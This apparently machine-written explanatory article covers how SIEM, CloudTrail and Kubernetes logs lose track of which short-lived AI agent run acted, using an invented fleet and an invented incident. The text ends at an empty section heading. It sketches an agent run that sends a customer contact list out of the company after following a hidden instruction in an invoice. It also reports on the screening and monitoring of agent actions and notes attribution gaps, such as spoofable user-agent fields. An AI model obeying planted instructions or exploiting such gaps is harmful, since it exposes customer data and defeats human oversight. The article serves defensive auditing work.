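# Audit logging and attribution for short-lived AI agents, and the limits of SIEM systems

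## How a SIEM records an action and names who did it

A security information and event management (SIEM) system is software that collects log records from many sources across an organisation's computers, converts them to a common format, searches them for suspicious patterns and stores them. SANS, which trains security staff, repeats a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes a SIEM as an application that gathers security data from the components of an information system and presents it "as actionable information via a single interface". Security teams use a SIEM to detect attacks in progress and to work out afterwards who did what.

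SIEM systems were designed for people, who keep an account for years, and services, which run on the same machines for months. An AI agent may exist for only three minutes. An organisation can start thousands of agents an hour, often with many sharing a credential, and have a record of every action but no way to tell which agent took it, on whose authority, or why. This section explains how a SIEM normally identifies who took an action, to help show where that information is lost.

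### Agents, runs and audit records

There is no generally accepted definition of "AI agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products, combines elements of several existing definitions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions" (quoted in jc-aiwiki). A tool is a function that the model can call, for instance to query a database, send an email or run a command. This definition suits auditing well because a tool call usually involves another system, which can record the call. Audit logging does not require deciding whether agents have an independent will, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* uses "autonomy" only to mean automation without a human in the loop.

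A name such as "the invoice agent" refers to a model, its instructions and a set of tools, which an organisation may launch ten thousand times. An agent run is one such launch, from start to end, and the orchestrator is the program or agent that starts the runs and gives them their tasks. Two runs of the same agent can receive different tasks, read different documents and take different actions, so a record that names only "the invoice agent" doesn't identify which run acted.

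An audit record is a log entry showing that an action took place, when and where it happened, its result, and the identity used. That identity normally comes from a credential, which is a secret or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The principal is the person, service or agent that the system then treats as the holder of the permission.

Logging, attribution and accountability are easy to confuse. Logging means writing audit records. Attribution means naming the agent run that performed an action and the principals on whose authority it acted. Accountability means being able to show, with evidence that others can check, who must answer for the action. An organisation can log thoroughly and still fail at attribution and accountability.

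The Anthropic study contains a mild example of this, though in research rather than a security investigation. For requests that customers sent through the company's public API, the researchers could analyze individual actions but could not link them into longer sequences to show that one agent did A, then B, then C. For Claude Code, the company's own coding product, they could link requests across sessions and follow a piece of work from start to finish.

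Identifying who performed an action used to be nearly enough to establish who was accountable for it. CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, a reference page on NIST's security requirements for government contractors, preserves an older wording that required organisations to trace the actions of individual users uniquely to those users "so they can be held accountable for their actions". An employee named in a log has to explain the action, but if the log names an agent run that has already ended, somebody still has to find the person or company behind the run, whether they launched it, wrote its instructions, approved its permissions or sold the agent.

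### One download, step by step

Suppose Ruth Pell, an account manager, downloads a customer's contact list from her company's document store on a Tuesday morning. (This example and the records below are invented.) The record of her download passes through the three tiers of a logging system that NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) describes: the machines that generate log data, the servers that receive, analyse and store it, and the consoles where staff monitor the results.

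It begins at the source. The document store serves the file and writes a line of text:

```
<110>Oct  6 10:17:42 docs01 docstore: user=rpell action=download
file=/customers/1187/contacts.csv bytes=2411724 src=10.4.7.22
status=ok session=8f21c
```

The store uses syslog, an old and very common logging format. A syslog message has only three parts: a number that encodes the message's type and severity, a timestamp with the machine's name or address, and the message itself. The number here is 110 (13 × 8 + 6), where 13 is the type for audit messages and 6 is informational severity. Syslog defines no standard fields inside the message text. NIST explains that this makes the format flexible for whoever writes the log but hard for software to read. Another product might record the same event as "rpell fetched contacts.csv".

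A collector then picks up the line and forwards it to a log server, either at once or in batches. Vendors often call the small program that does this on each machine an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI. NXLog's *SIEM (Security Information and Event Management)* describes such a program as filtering and enriching records, and translating them into the SIEM's own categories, before sending them on. A collector that filters out routine informational messages would drop this one, and the SIEM would receive no record of the download. The original line normally remains in the document store's own log file until the store deletes it.

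On the server, a parser splits the line into values and then normalises them, which means putting each into a common field. NIST gives the example of one system that logs the time on a twelve-hour clock under "Timestamp", while another uses a twenty-four-hour clock under "Event Time" and keeps the time zone in a separate field. The timestamp in Pell's record has no year or time zone, so the parser adds both from its settings for that machine.

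So far the record contains an account name and a network address. Enrichment makes these useful to an investigator. The SIEM looks up the account in the company's identity directory, which lists employees and their accounts, and the address in the inventory of machines.

| Field | In the source's line | After parsing and enrichment | Where the addition came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Oct 6 10:17:42 | 2026-10-06 14:17:42 UTC | Parser settings |
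| Event type | download | File access: download | Parser |
| Object | /customers/1187/contacts.csv | Same path, labelled "customer data" | Data classification list |
| Machine | docs01 | docs01, document store, production | Machine inventory |
| Client | 10.4.7.22 | Laptop LT-2291, issued 5 October 2026 | Machine inventory |
| Account | rpell | rpell | (unchanged) |
| Person | (absent) | Ruth Pell, account manager, commercial team | Identity directory |
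| Outcome | ok | Success | Parser |
| Session | 8f21c | 8f21c | (unchanged) |

The document store's log line does not contain Ruth Pell's name. The store received a request with a valid session for the account "rpell", and the SIEM added her name afterwards by looking up the account in a directory. The attribution depends entirely on this lookup, which returns one name for a credential regardless of who can use it. The name is certain to be correct only if exactly one actor could use the credential at the time of the request and the directory's entry for it at that time pointed to that actor. If Pell has told a colleague her password, two actors can use the credential, but the enriched record will still show "Ruth Pell" without indicating any doubt.

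The SIEM then correlates the records, which means it looks for relationships between them. According to NIST, the most common method is a rule that matches entries from one or more sources by their logged values, such as timestamps, addresses and event types. The company might have a rule that fires when three things happen in order within an hour: an account signs in from a device it has not used before, the same account downloads a file labelled as customer data, and the device then sends more than one megabyte to an address outside the company. The three records come from the sign-in service, the document store and the web proxy. The first two share an account name, but the proxy recorded only a network address, so the rule has to link its record to the others through the device.

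The rule also depends on the log sources' clocks agreeing. If the proxy's clock is twenty minutes slow, an upload made ten minutes after the download will appear to come before it, and the rule will not trigger. NIST advises organisations to synchronise the clocks of their log sources for this reason, and notes that analysts may otherwise have to adjust the timestamps from a machine whose clock is wrong.

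When correlation succeeds, the SIEM usually writes a new log entry combining the related records and raises an alert if the pattern calls for investigation. An analyst opens the alert, reads the three records and calls Pell. She explains that she got a new laptop on Monday and that the customer had asked for a corrected copy of its own contact list through its own file-sharing site. Her manager confirms this, and the analyst closes the alert. The records showed what had happened and, through the directory, who had done it, but the analyst learned why from the phone call.

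Finally, the SIEM stores the logs. NIST's guide distinguishes retention, the routine archiving of logs, from preservation, which means keeping logs that would normally be discarded but are relevant to an incident. It also recommends computing a message digest for each archived log file, a short value derived from the file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the digest completely, so anyone who recomputes it can detect an alteration, provided that nobody could alter the stored digest as well.

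### What NIST asks a record to contain

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies work from and that many other organisations borrow. Its control AU-3, in the family on audit and accountability, sets the contents of an audit record. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, a page from one such borrower's own catalogue, reproduces the six items. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* adds NIST's guidance on what information might satisfy them. Pell's download supplies all six:

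| What the record must establish | Information that may serve | In Pell's record |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Event description, filename | Download of contacts.csv |
| When it occurred | Timestamp | 14:17:42 UTC |
| Where it occurred | Source and destination addresses, filename | docs01, from 10.4.7.22 |
| Source of the event | User or process identifier | rpell |
| Outcome | Success or failure, filename | Success |
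| Identity of the individuals, subjects or objects involved | User or process identifier, filename | rpell, contacts.csv |

Open Security Architecture lists AU-3 for systems of low, moderate and high sensitivity, so the control amounts to a minimum standard for audit records in general.

A process identifier or the name of a service account, which belongs to a piece of software and not to a person, is enough to fill the identity item in AU-3's minimum list. A record that "svc-reports" successfully downloaded contacts.csv therefore meets AU-3 even if four hundred agent runs were using that account at the time. The list also has no item for the authority behind an action or its purpose. For Pell, the company could fill that gap from outside the log, through its directory, its organisation chart and the telephone. Organisations can record more than AU-3 requires, and under the newer wording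 of the contractor requirement on CSF Tools they must provide additional information as needed, though they decide what they need. That wording also replaces the older demand for unique tracing with the same six items, so the requirement now specifies what goes into a record instead of what an investigator should be able to do with it.

NIST's final guide to managing logs dates from 2006. NIST released the first revision in October 2023 and lists it as a draft. In November 2025, the project's web page, *Log Management* (2021), still described the agency as working through public comments on that draft.

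The 2006 guide explains how log management works. Its draft revision, *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), sets out what an organisation should decide. For each type of log source, the organisation should determine which events to record and which details to include, such as the identity of the source. It should also decide how to synchronise clocks and format timestamps, how to correlate events across sources, and when to move records from active storage to "cold" storage, which is cheaper but slower to read. Finally, it should find out whether a source might accidentally capture passwords, private keys or access tokens, since a log that contains working credentials is worth stealing.

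Scarfone and Souppaya warn that recording more is not necessarily better, and want every log to serve a purpose. They also report that some organisations put security ahead of cost and convenience by keeping nearly everything for a short time in case they need it. Their guide offers little help with attribution. Its glossary defines 21 terms, including event correlation and log normalisation, but has no entry for identity, attribution or accountability. In its questions to reviewers, NIST asks whether the guide should address how generative AI and other new technologies may change log planning.

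### How a baseline works

A correlation rule detects only what someone has described in advance. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) instead learns how each user or entity normally behaves and looks for departures from that behaviour. Entities are everything other than people, such as servers, laptops and service accounts. Scarfone and Souppaya list this kind of monitoring as a component of a logging infrastructure, alongside the SIEM.

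The software first groups past records by identity, then calculates a baseline for each group, which is a set of measurements over a fixed period. In *AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale*, a practitioner's article with sample queries, Kale (2026) suggests measuring, over thirty days, the services an identity contacts, the sizes of its requests (the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles), its active hours, how often it makes requests and how it retries after a failure. The software then compares new activity under the same identity with the baseline.

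For a quantity, the simplest comparison is a standard score, z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is today's value, μ is the average over the period and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread. If Pell downloads 12 customer files on an average day with a standard deviation of 4, a day with 14 downloads scores 0.5, which is too low to raise an alert. A day with 60 scores 12, and the software raises an alert. For a category, the software checks whether the value is in the baseline set. Kale gives a sample rule that fires when an agent contacts a service outside the set in its baseline, if the baseline was updated within the past seven days.

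Unlike a fixed threshold, a baseline adapts to what a data pipeline usually does. Kale observes that a pipeline that legitimately sends large requests will trip a one-megabyte limit every day, until the security team learns to ignore the alert. But a baseline built from thirty days of history under one identity requires that identity to have existed for thirty days, and an individual agent run has not existed that long.

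### What the method takes for granted

The most basic assumption is that identities last. The directory lookup works only if the account's entry still exists when somebody reads the record, perhaps months later. The baseline requires a history of the account's activity, and so does the correlation rule above, which checks for a device that the account "has not used before". Employee accounts meet these requirements without special effort. Pell has had the same account since she joined, and if she leaves, the company can keep a note of who "rpell" was.

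Attribution also depends on each credential belonging to one actor, so that H(c, t) has a single member. This condition has never held perfectly. Administrators have long shared root passwords, and the old requirement to trace users "uniquely" would have been unnecessary if every credential already had only one user. Organisations can enforce the rule fairly well for people by issuing each employee an account, forbidding sharing, and requiring a fingerprint or a code from a phone at sign-in. Service accounts were always the weak spot, but a tolerable one, because a single service used the account, an identifiable team ran that service, and it did much the same thing every day.

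The last assumption is that an investigator can find out why the actor did it. No product manual mentions this, because it concerns what happens after the SIEM has finished. The investigator can ask a person what he or she intended. People lie, but a lie is also evidence, and colleagues and emails can contradict it. With conventional software, the investigator can read the code, which usually shows why the program did what it did. Neither method works well for an agent run, because the run is over by the time anyone asks and its code (a model, some instructions and a list of tools) is the same whether it behaved well or badly. The difference comes mostly from the task and the text that the particular run read, and an ordinary audit record contains neither.

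Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* offers security chiefs advice that is relevant to the first two assumptions. It tells them to establish whose identity each agent action happens under, whether they can tell agent actions from user actions, and whether the records reach their SIEM. Many organisations apparently cannot answer these questions. Kale cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 68% of organisations could not distinguish the activity of AI agents from that of humans. He gives no sample size, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

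Kale argues that the SIEM and cloud providers' audit logs already contain the necessary data, and that security teams simply haven't configured them to search for agents. He makes a good case that agents can be separated from people, since a query can find every agent account if they all carry a prefix such as "ai-". But in his sample output, an account called "ai-coding-bot" reads secrets in a production system 47 times. The prefix shows that an agent did this, but nothing in the output identifies which run was responsible, or even whether it was one run or 47.

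### How many agents there are

Surveys show that AI agents have become common in business, but not how often they run. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* reports a Google Cloud survey of 3,466 senior business leaders, in which more than half had deployed AI agents and 39% had more than ten in production. Respondents most likely counted something like "the invoice agent" as one agent, though it might run a handful of times a day or several thousand. Kale cites another Cloud Security Alliance survey, from April 2026, in which 82% of enterprises had agents in their infrastructure that they had not known about. Those enterprises can hardly count their agents' runs reliably.

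The best public figure comes from Anthropic, which builds agents. It stated on 17 September 2026 that about 30,000 agents had been doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on what Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* calls its "most-used internal platform". The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) gives the same number and adds that the company screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August the screening covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. According to Mint, a separate system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

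These are the company's own numbers, and an AI laboratory is surely near the top of the range. A billion decisions over August's 744 hours is about 1.3 million an hour, or about 45 an hour for each of the 30,000 agents if both figures cover the same agents. The number of runs can't be calculated from these figures, because the number of agents running at one moment equals the rate at which they start multiplied by how long they last. Thirty thousand at once could mean 3,750 new runs an hour lasting eight hours each, or 600,000 an hour lasting three minutes each. Neither news report gives the rate or the duration. The rate makes a large difference for attribution because a SIEM has to tell apart every run that ever started, including those that have ended.

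The calculations use an invented example fleet. Its orchestrator starts 6,000 agent runs an hour. Each run lasts three minutes and performs 50 actions, and each action produces one audit record.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs alive at any moment | 6,000 per hour × 1/20 hour | 300 |
| Actions per hour | 6,000 × 50 | 300,000 |
| Actions per second | 300,000 ÷ 3,600 | about 83 |
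| Runs per day | 6,000 × 24 | 144,000 |
| Actions per day | 300,000 × 24 | 7.2 million |

The fleet has 300 runs in progress at a time, a hundredth as many as Anthropic's, but its runs are much busier. Each takes one action every 3.6 seconds, while each of Anthropic's makes about one decision every 80 seconds, although a "decision" may not be quite the same unit as an action. The example is therefore more like short, mechanical jobs, such as checking invoices or sorting support tickets, than long research tasks.

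## How a short-lived agent's identity goes missing from the log

Suppose that the example fleet works for Ruth Pell's company and that its orchestrator numbers the runs from midnight. At 10:16:30 on 7 October, the day after Pell's own download, the orchestrator starts run 61650 to answer a customer's question about an invoice, which Pell has passed on. At 10:17:42 the run downloads contacts.csv. Nine seconds later it sends the file to an address outside the company, and at 10:19:30 it ends. An investigator can lose track of run 61650 in six ways, and several can happen at once. (The sample records are invented and shortened, but those from real products follow the real formats.)

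### Many runs share a service account

The simplest way to run a fleet is to give all of it one account:

```
<110>Oct  7 10:17:42 docs01 docstore: user=svc-agents action=download
file=/customers/1187/contacts.csv bytes=2411724 src=10.4.9.2
status=ok session=a90d2
```

The orchestrator opened session a90d2 early that morning and hands it to every run it starts. All the runs also go through the gateway at 10.4.9.2, so the line would look the same whichever run had downloaded the file. Exabeam's white paper *Agent Behavior Analytics* describes this as common. Agents inherit service accounts, API keys or user tokens, and the log records each action under whichever credential that step used. Exabeam is a SIEM vendor that sells a product for this problem, but the incidents of 2026 included a real case, in which OpenAI's agents shared a credential for a package service.

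Let H(c, t) be the set of actors that can use credential c at time t. For svc-agents, this set contains every run alive at time t. By Little's law, its average size is 100 new runs a minute × 3 minutes per run = 300 runs. An investigator who knows which credential was used and the exact time of the download still has about 300 candidates. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so the missing information is log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits.

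The time may also be uncertain, for instance because a machine's clock is wrong. If the investigator knows only that the download happened within a ten-minute window, every run active during that window is a candidate. These runs started either during the window or in the three minutes before it, so at 100 starts per minute there are 100 × (10 + 3) = 1,300 candidates.

| What the investigator knows besides the shared credential | Candidates | Missing information |
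|---|---|---|
| Exact time | 300 | 8.2 bits |
| A ten-minute window | 1,300 | 10.3 bits |
| The day | about 144,000 | 17.1 bits |
| Exact time, if each hour's runs all start together | 6,000 | 12.6 bits |

Little's law holds for long-run averages, whether the runs start at regular intervals or at random. The figure of 8.2 bits is correct only if every run used the shared credential and was equally likely to download the file. If only one task in ten involved customer records, and the orchestrator had kept its list of tasks, 30 candidates would remain. Bursts increase the number of candidates. If an orchestrator launched 6,000 runs together on the hour, an average of 300 would still be alive over that hour, but all 6,000 would be alive during the three minutes in which they ran.

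A very short label would be enough to identify each run in the log. Two letters can distinguish 300 live runs, since there are 676 two-letter combinations, and four letters could label every run in a day. The document store doesn't log this label because it never receives one.

### What CloudTrail records for an assumed role

Cloud platforms do have places for a label. CloudTrail is the service that logs requests in an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Programs there often work through a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. The caller sends a request named AssumeRole to AWS's token service and gets back credentials that expire. Every later request with those credentials produces a record whose identity fields AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* defines. If the contact list were in AWS storage, the download might look like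 this:

```
"eventTime": "2026-10-07T14:17:42Z",
"eventName": "GetObject",
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/AgentReader/session1",
  "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLEKEY01",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": {"type": "Role", "userName": "AgentReader"},
    "attributes": {"creationDate": "2026-10-07T13:40:03Z"}
  }
}
```

The "arn" is AWS's full name for the identity, and it ends with the role (AgentReader) and a session name (session1). The access key ID identifies this set of temporary credentials, although AWS warns that the field may be missing or empty. The creation date shows that AWS issued the credentials 37 minutes before the download. No run lasts longer than three minutes, so run 61650 can't have requested them. The orchestrator probably requested them and then handed them out. An investigator can use the key ID to find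 the original AssumeRole request, but that request will identify only the orchestrator.

Two fields can hold something better. The first is the session name. AssumeRole won't work without one, but it accepts a constant such as "session1". Since April 2020 administrators have been able to refuse the role to callers that don't give a prescribed session name, as AWS's *Now easily identify the identity responsible for the actions performed* (2020) explains. A year later AWS (2021) introduced a field named source identity, so that investigators would no longer have to piece together several CloudTrail entries, potentially from several accounts, to find out who had acted. If the orchestrator requests a separate session for each run and fills in both fields, the record for the download contains these two values:

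```
"arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/AgentReader/run-61650",
"sourceIdentity": "rpell"
```

The record now has the run, in the session name, and the person who asked for the work, in the source identity. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change the source identity during a session, and it carries over when a program uses one role to assume another (role chaining), so it still identifies the same person. Each new AssumeRole request can have its own session name, so that field can identify a single run.

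The caller supplies the values of both fields. AWS states that it doesn't control the source identity's value and that customers must control how callers provide it. This is manageable for people. For example, one of AWS's sample policies accepts only a user's own account name. But an orchestrator signs in as itself and then starts 6,000 runs an hour. AWS can require the orchestrator to fill in the field, but has nothing to check "run-61650" or "rpell" against. CloudTrail also leaves out the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of someone who signed in through a company directory.

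A SIEM can still mishandle a correct label. Sumo Logic's *August 27, 2024* (2024), a release note from another SIEM vendor, says the company's software takes the username from the source identity or, if there is none, from the end of the arn. With the record above, the username would be "rpell", and the run's name would appear only in the arn. Without a source identity, the fleet would produce 144,000 new "users" a day. Sumo Logic warns that session names that change can cause false positives, and says an earlier way of avoiding them also hid real people's use of roles.

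### A run uses a person's token

Pell could also connect the agent to her own account, as people do when they let an assistant read their email. The run then uses a token issued in her name:

```
<110>Oct  7 10:17:42 docs01 docstore: user=rpell action=download
file=/customers/1187/contacts.csv bytes=2411724 src=10.4.9.2
status=ok session=b3e70
```

Apart from the date, this record differs from the one for her own download only in the session and the network address. The SIEM will look up "rpell" and add "Ruth Pell, account manager, commercial team", as it did the day before. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, an article by the identity vendor Auth0, describes an agent that uses a stored token to fetch sales data from Salesforce, and says the audit trail can make this look like normal access by the user. Pell may be away from her desk at the time, because she authorises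 the connection once and the agent can use it later in the background.

An agent logged under a person's name is easier to miss than one logged under a shared service account. An analyst who finds "svc-agents" knows that any of 300 agents could be responsible, but "Ruth Pell" looks like a complete answer. If the analyst phones her and she truthfully denies downloading the file, the log appears to contradict her because it records only that her account was used.

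The record still shows whose authority the run used, which the shared account's record doesn't. Auth0 cites this as an advantage of user tokens but concedes that they don't fully solve the problem. An adequate record needs to name both the run and the person whose authority it used. Kubernetes, widely used open-source software for running programs across many machines, has fields for both. Its *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* defines "user" as the identity that signed in and "impersonatedUser" as the one it asked to act as. The log records both names when a run signs in as itself and impersonates Pell, but only Pell's when the run presents Pell's token.

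AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes a kind of role session in which CloudTrail logs the person's user ID with every action the role takes. When an outside company has temporary permission to work in a customer's account, CloudTrail also has a field for that company's account number. This field can identify which company acted, but not which of its runs.

### A sub-agent inherits its parent's credential

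Now suppose that run 61650 has a correct label but divides up its work. It starts one sub-agent to find the documents it needs and another to prepare the reply, and gives both its own credentials:

```
14:17:20Z ListObjects AgentReader/run-61650 sourceIdentity=rpell
14:17:42Z GetObject   AgentReader/run-61650 sourceIdentity=rpell
14:17:51Z PutObject   AgentReader/run-61650 sourceIdentity=rpell
```

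The parent listed the files, the first sub-agent downloaded one, and the second copied it elsewhere, but CloudTrail recorded a single session. The investigator can't tell whether the parent told the second sub-agent to copy the file or the sub-agent decided to after reading something, and the two problems need different fixes.

With role chaining, each sub-agent can have its own session name, such as "run-61650-b", while the source identity remains "rpell". Each record then shows the start and end of the chain. The steps in between can be recovered from the AssumeRole records if the organisation has kept them and can match them. The orchestrator can't put the whole chain into the source identity because that value is set before the sub-agents exist. The value is also limited to 64 characters, which is too short for even two standard 36-character identifiers.

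Authority may also not pass along a single chain. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, divide authority into five layers: the person, the organisation that deploys the agent, the orchestrator, its sub-agents and the systems they call. They note that grants of authority can branch and merge. If one sub-agent looks up a price for two tasks, one from Pell and one from her manager, a field for a single source can name only one of them. Delegation tokens, which record each grant as it happens, are a more direct remedy.

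### An address or a container name passes to another run

Some systems record no account at all. The company's web proxy wrote only this when the run sent the file out:

```
Oct  7 10:17:51 proxy02 src=10.6.1.77 method=POST
dest=files.example.net bytes_out=2411724
```

A SIEM can find the owner of an employee laptop's address in the machine inventory, but for a run in Kubernetes, the owner of an address changes every few minutes. Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers, and a pod usually has its own address while it exists. According to *Amazon VPC CNI*, AWS's guide to the networking software in its Kubernetes service, the software holds a deleted pod's address for 30 seconds before making it available to new pods. This gives every machine in the cluster time to update its network rules, but it's far too short to help an investigator.

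Suppose each run in the example fleet has its own pod and the fleet has 500 addresses. With 100 new runs a minute, each address passes to a new run every five minutes on average. At any moment, about 300 addresses are in use, 50 are in the 30-second pause and 150 are free.

An analyst must therefore look up which run has 10.6.1.77 soon after the action. If the action fell at a random point in the run's three minutes, a lookup one minute later has a two-in-three chance of finding the same run. After three minutes it has no chance. Much later, the address belongs to a different run about 60% of the time and is unassigned the other 40%. Finding it unassigned is better, because that can't point the analyst to the wrong run. An analyst who checks at 11:20 might find run 67850, which started at 11:18:30 and is about the twelfth to have the address since run 61650.

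A record of which run had each address, with start and end times, solves this as long as the clocks agree. If the proxy's clock were twenty minutes slow, the lookup would be off by about four runs.

Container names can be reused even faster. An orchestrator that names its pods invoice-agent-0 to invoice-agent-299 gives each name to a new run about every three minutes. Kubernetes also gives each pod a unique identifier (UID) to distinguish pods that have had the same name. According to *Managing Service Accounts* in the Kubernetes documentation, Kubernetes rejects a token if its UID doesn't match the pod's, so a new pod can't use the token of an old one with the same name. The SIEM loses this distinction if its parser keeps the pod's name and discards the UID.

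### The link from the run to its name disappears

Even a unique identifier is useful only while something connects it to the run and its task. Suppose that run 61650 also read a password from the cluster. The Kubernetes audit log would contain something like this:

```
"verb": "get",
"objectRef": {"resource": "secrets", "name": "crm-password"},
"user": {
  "username": "system:serviceaccount:agents:invoice-agent",
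  "extra": {
    "authentication.kubernetes.io/pod-name": ["invoice-agent-7"],
    "authentication.kubernetes.io/pod-uid": ["4c1f0a92-..."],
    "authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id": ["JTI=b7730e15-..."]
  }
}
```

This is better than the CloudTrail record in one respect, because Kubernetes adds the pod's details itself instead of relying on the orchestrator to supply them. But pod 4c1f0a92 ended at 10:19:30 and can no longer be looked up in the cluster. The orchestrator had an entry linking the pod to run 61650 and to Pell's request. If it deleted that entry when the run finished, as a program might to save memory, the investigator has the pod's exact identifier but can't use it to find the run or the request.

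The credential ID can be used to partly trace a request back to its source. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*, the proposal that introduced the ID, describes an administrator who notices strange requests from an unknown service account. The administrator takes the credential ID from one of those requests and searches the audit log for the entry recording when Kubernetes issued that credential, which shows who requested it. The administrator can then repeat the search for the requester's own credential.

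For an ordinary pod, though, the token is requested by the kubelet, the program that starts pods on each machine, so the search ends at a machine. To find out who wanted the pod, Bob needs the separate audit record of its creation, which will probably contain the orchestrator's service account. The proposal lists putting the requester's identity into the token as out of scope.

The search also depends on what the organisation chose to record. The default level in a Kubernetes audit policy is "None", so a request that matches no rule leaves no record. If someone leaves out token requests to save space, Bob can't search this way, even though the log still records what the pods did.

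A token can also remain valid after its run ends. By default, a pod's token lasts an hour. Kubernetes stops accepting it soon after the pod is gone, but its documentation warns that outside services that check only the signature will accept it until it expires. A copy of run 61650's token could therefore work on those services for almost an hour after the run ended. If someone used the copy at 10:50, the record would show the run's pod and UID even though the run didn't make the request.

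A pod's UID identifies a single run only if the pod handles just one. An orchestrator may reuse a pod for successive runs to avoid start-up delays, and those runs then share its UID. A credential ID also doesn't identify who holds the credential. In the sample record in *Kubernetes Audit Logs*, a guide to feeding these logs into a SIEM, the ID is a certificate's fingerprint, which would be the same for anyone with a copy of the certificate and its key.

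### One task crosses systems that share no identifier

Answering a single question about an invoice might involve the customer database, cloud storage and a Kubernetes cluster:

```
10:17:31 crm         user=rpell@example.com   request=5QX81
10:17:42 cloudtrail  AgentReader/session1     eventID=6d2f03...
10:17:49 kubernetes  agents:invoice-agent     auditID=cc904e...
```

Each line has a unique identifier, but it identifies a single request, not the task. According to Exabeam, work like this appears in the logs as the activity of unrelated entities. Matching lines by time doesn't help much either, because the fleet takes about 83 actions a second, or more than 900 in the eleven seconds between the first two lines.

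The split can occur within a single provider. AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail* describes what happens when a program in one account assumes a role in another. The calling account's log records the request for the role, but the program uses the role in the other account, so an investigator with access to only one account sees only part of the activity.

Software teams already join such records with a trace identifier, which each program passes to the next. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) consider the existing web standard for trace identifiers a possible basis, but say it needs extending to carry identity, delegation and authorisation state. Their document is an individual draft with no formal status at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. In their example, a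 traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Even if all three companies had complete logs of their own part, the traveller would still not know whose agent had made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

### CloudTrail and Kubernetes compared

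Together, the two logs have fields for most of the information an investigator wants, but those fields get their values from different sources.

| To identify | CloudTrail | Kubernetes audit log | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role or service account | Session issuer | Username | The platform |
| Particular credential | Access key ID | Credential ID | The platform |
| Run | Session name | Pod UID, if each run has its own pod | The caller in AWS; the platform in Kubernetes |
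| Person behind the request | Source identity, or the user ID in identity-enhanced sessions | Impersonated user | Usually the caller or the company's sign-in system |
| Client software | User agent | User agent | The caller |
| Network origin | Source address | List of source addresses | In Kubernetes, the caller can set all but the last |

A developer can put the run's number in the user agent, a free-text description of the client software sent with each request. This would take a few minutes and help trace honest mistakes. However, the Kubernetes documentation warns that the field "must not be trusted", because any client can write anything there, including another run's number.

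Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists seven questions that people should be able to answer from its log, including what happened, when, who initiated it and from where, but not why it happened.

### Containers and serverless functions came first

All six failures can happen without AI. Containers that last only minutes have existed for years, and a serverless function (code that a cloud provider runs on demand) may finish in less than a second. A critic could reasonably say that AI agents are just a new example of an old problem in cloud logging.

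The features described above mostly support the critic. AWS added its session-name condition in 2020 and source identity in 2021, for people and applications that share roles. Kubernetes developed pod tokens and credential IDs for ordinary software. The arithmetic is also the same for any program. If a function is called 6,000 times an hour and each call lasts three minutes, an average of 300 calls are running at once, which again leaves 300 candidates. CloudTrail can record the function for which AWS issued a set of credentials, but the function's name, like "the invoice agent", covers every launch.

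Short lifetimes, shared accounts, recycled addresses and deleted mappings are therefore old problems, and organisations that solved them for containers have much of what they need for agents. But with agents, it matters more which of the 300 candidates acted. Three hundred copies of a conventional invoice program run the same code. If one of them downloads a contact list, a developer can find the line responsible and correct it for all the copies, often without needing the missing 8.2 bits that would identify the copy.

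Three hundred runs of an agent also share their code, but the code doesn't determine what they do in the same way. Run 61650 may have downloaded the contact list because the customer's invoice contained a hidden instruction to do so, while the other 299 read harmless invoices and behaved well. To find the cause, the company has to find the run and then the text it read. Exabeam says that two executions of the same agent workflow may take completely different sequences of actions. Surapani and colleagues describe how planning steps, retrieved documents, tool results and sub-agents can come between a person's request and the resulting action.

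The same review identifies a second change. When an agent uses tools, the model that chooses an action, the person who asked for the task, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. This allows a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone else tricks into using its legitimate authority. Conventional software can be a confused deputy too, but its developers decide in advance which requests it can make. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that an agent's permissions may change while it works, as it starts sub-agents or asks a person for approval. So a record of its starting permissions may be out of date by the time it acts.

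Older automation has some of the same problems. A build server runs whatever code a developer last submitted, so its own code doesn't explain its actions either, and after a break-in investigators need to know which of 300 identical containers the attacker controlled. But the build server's instructions are normally in version control, where an investigator can read them and run them again. The text that guided an agent may have existed only in the run's working memory, and even if somebody saved it, rerunning the model on it may not produce the same action.

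## Why baselines, correlation rules and alerts work poorly on short-lived agents

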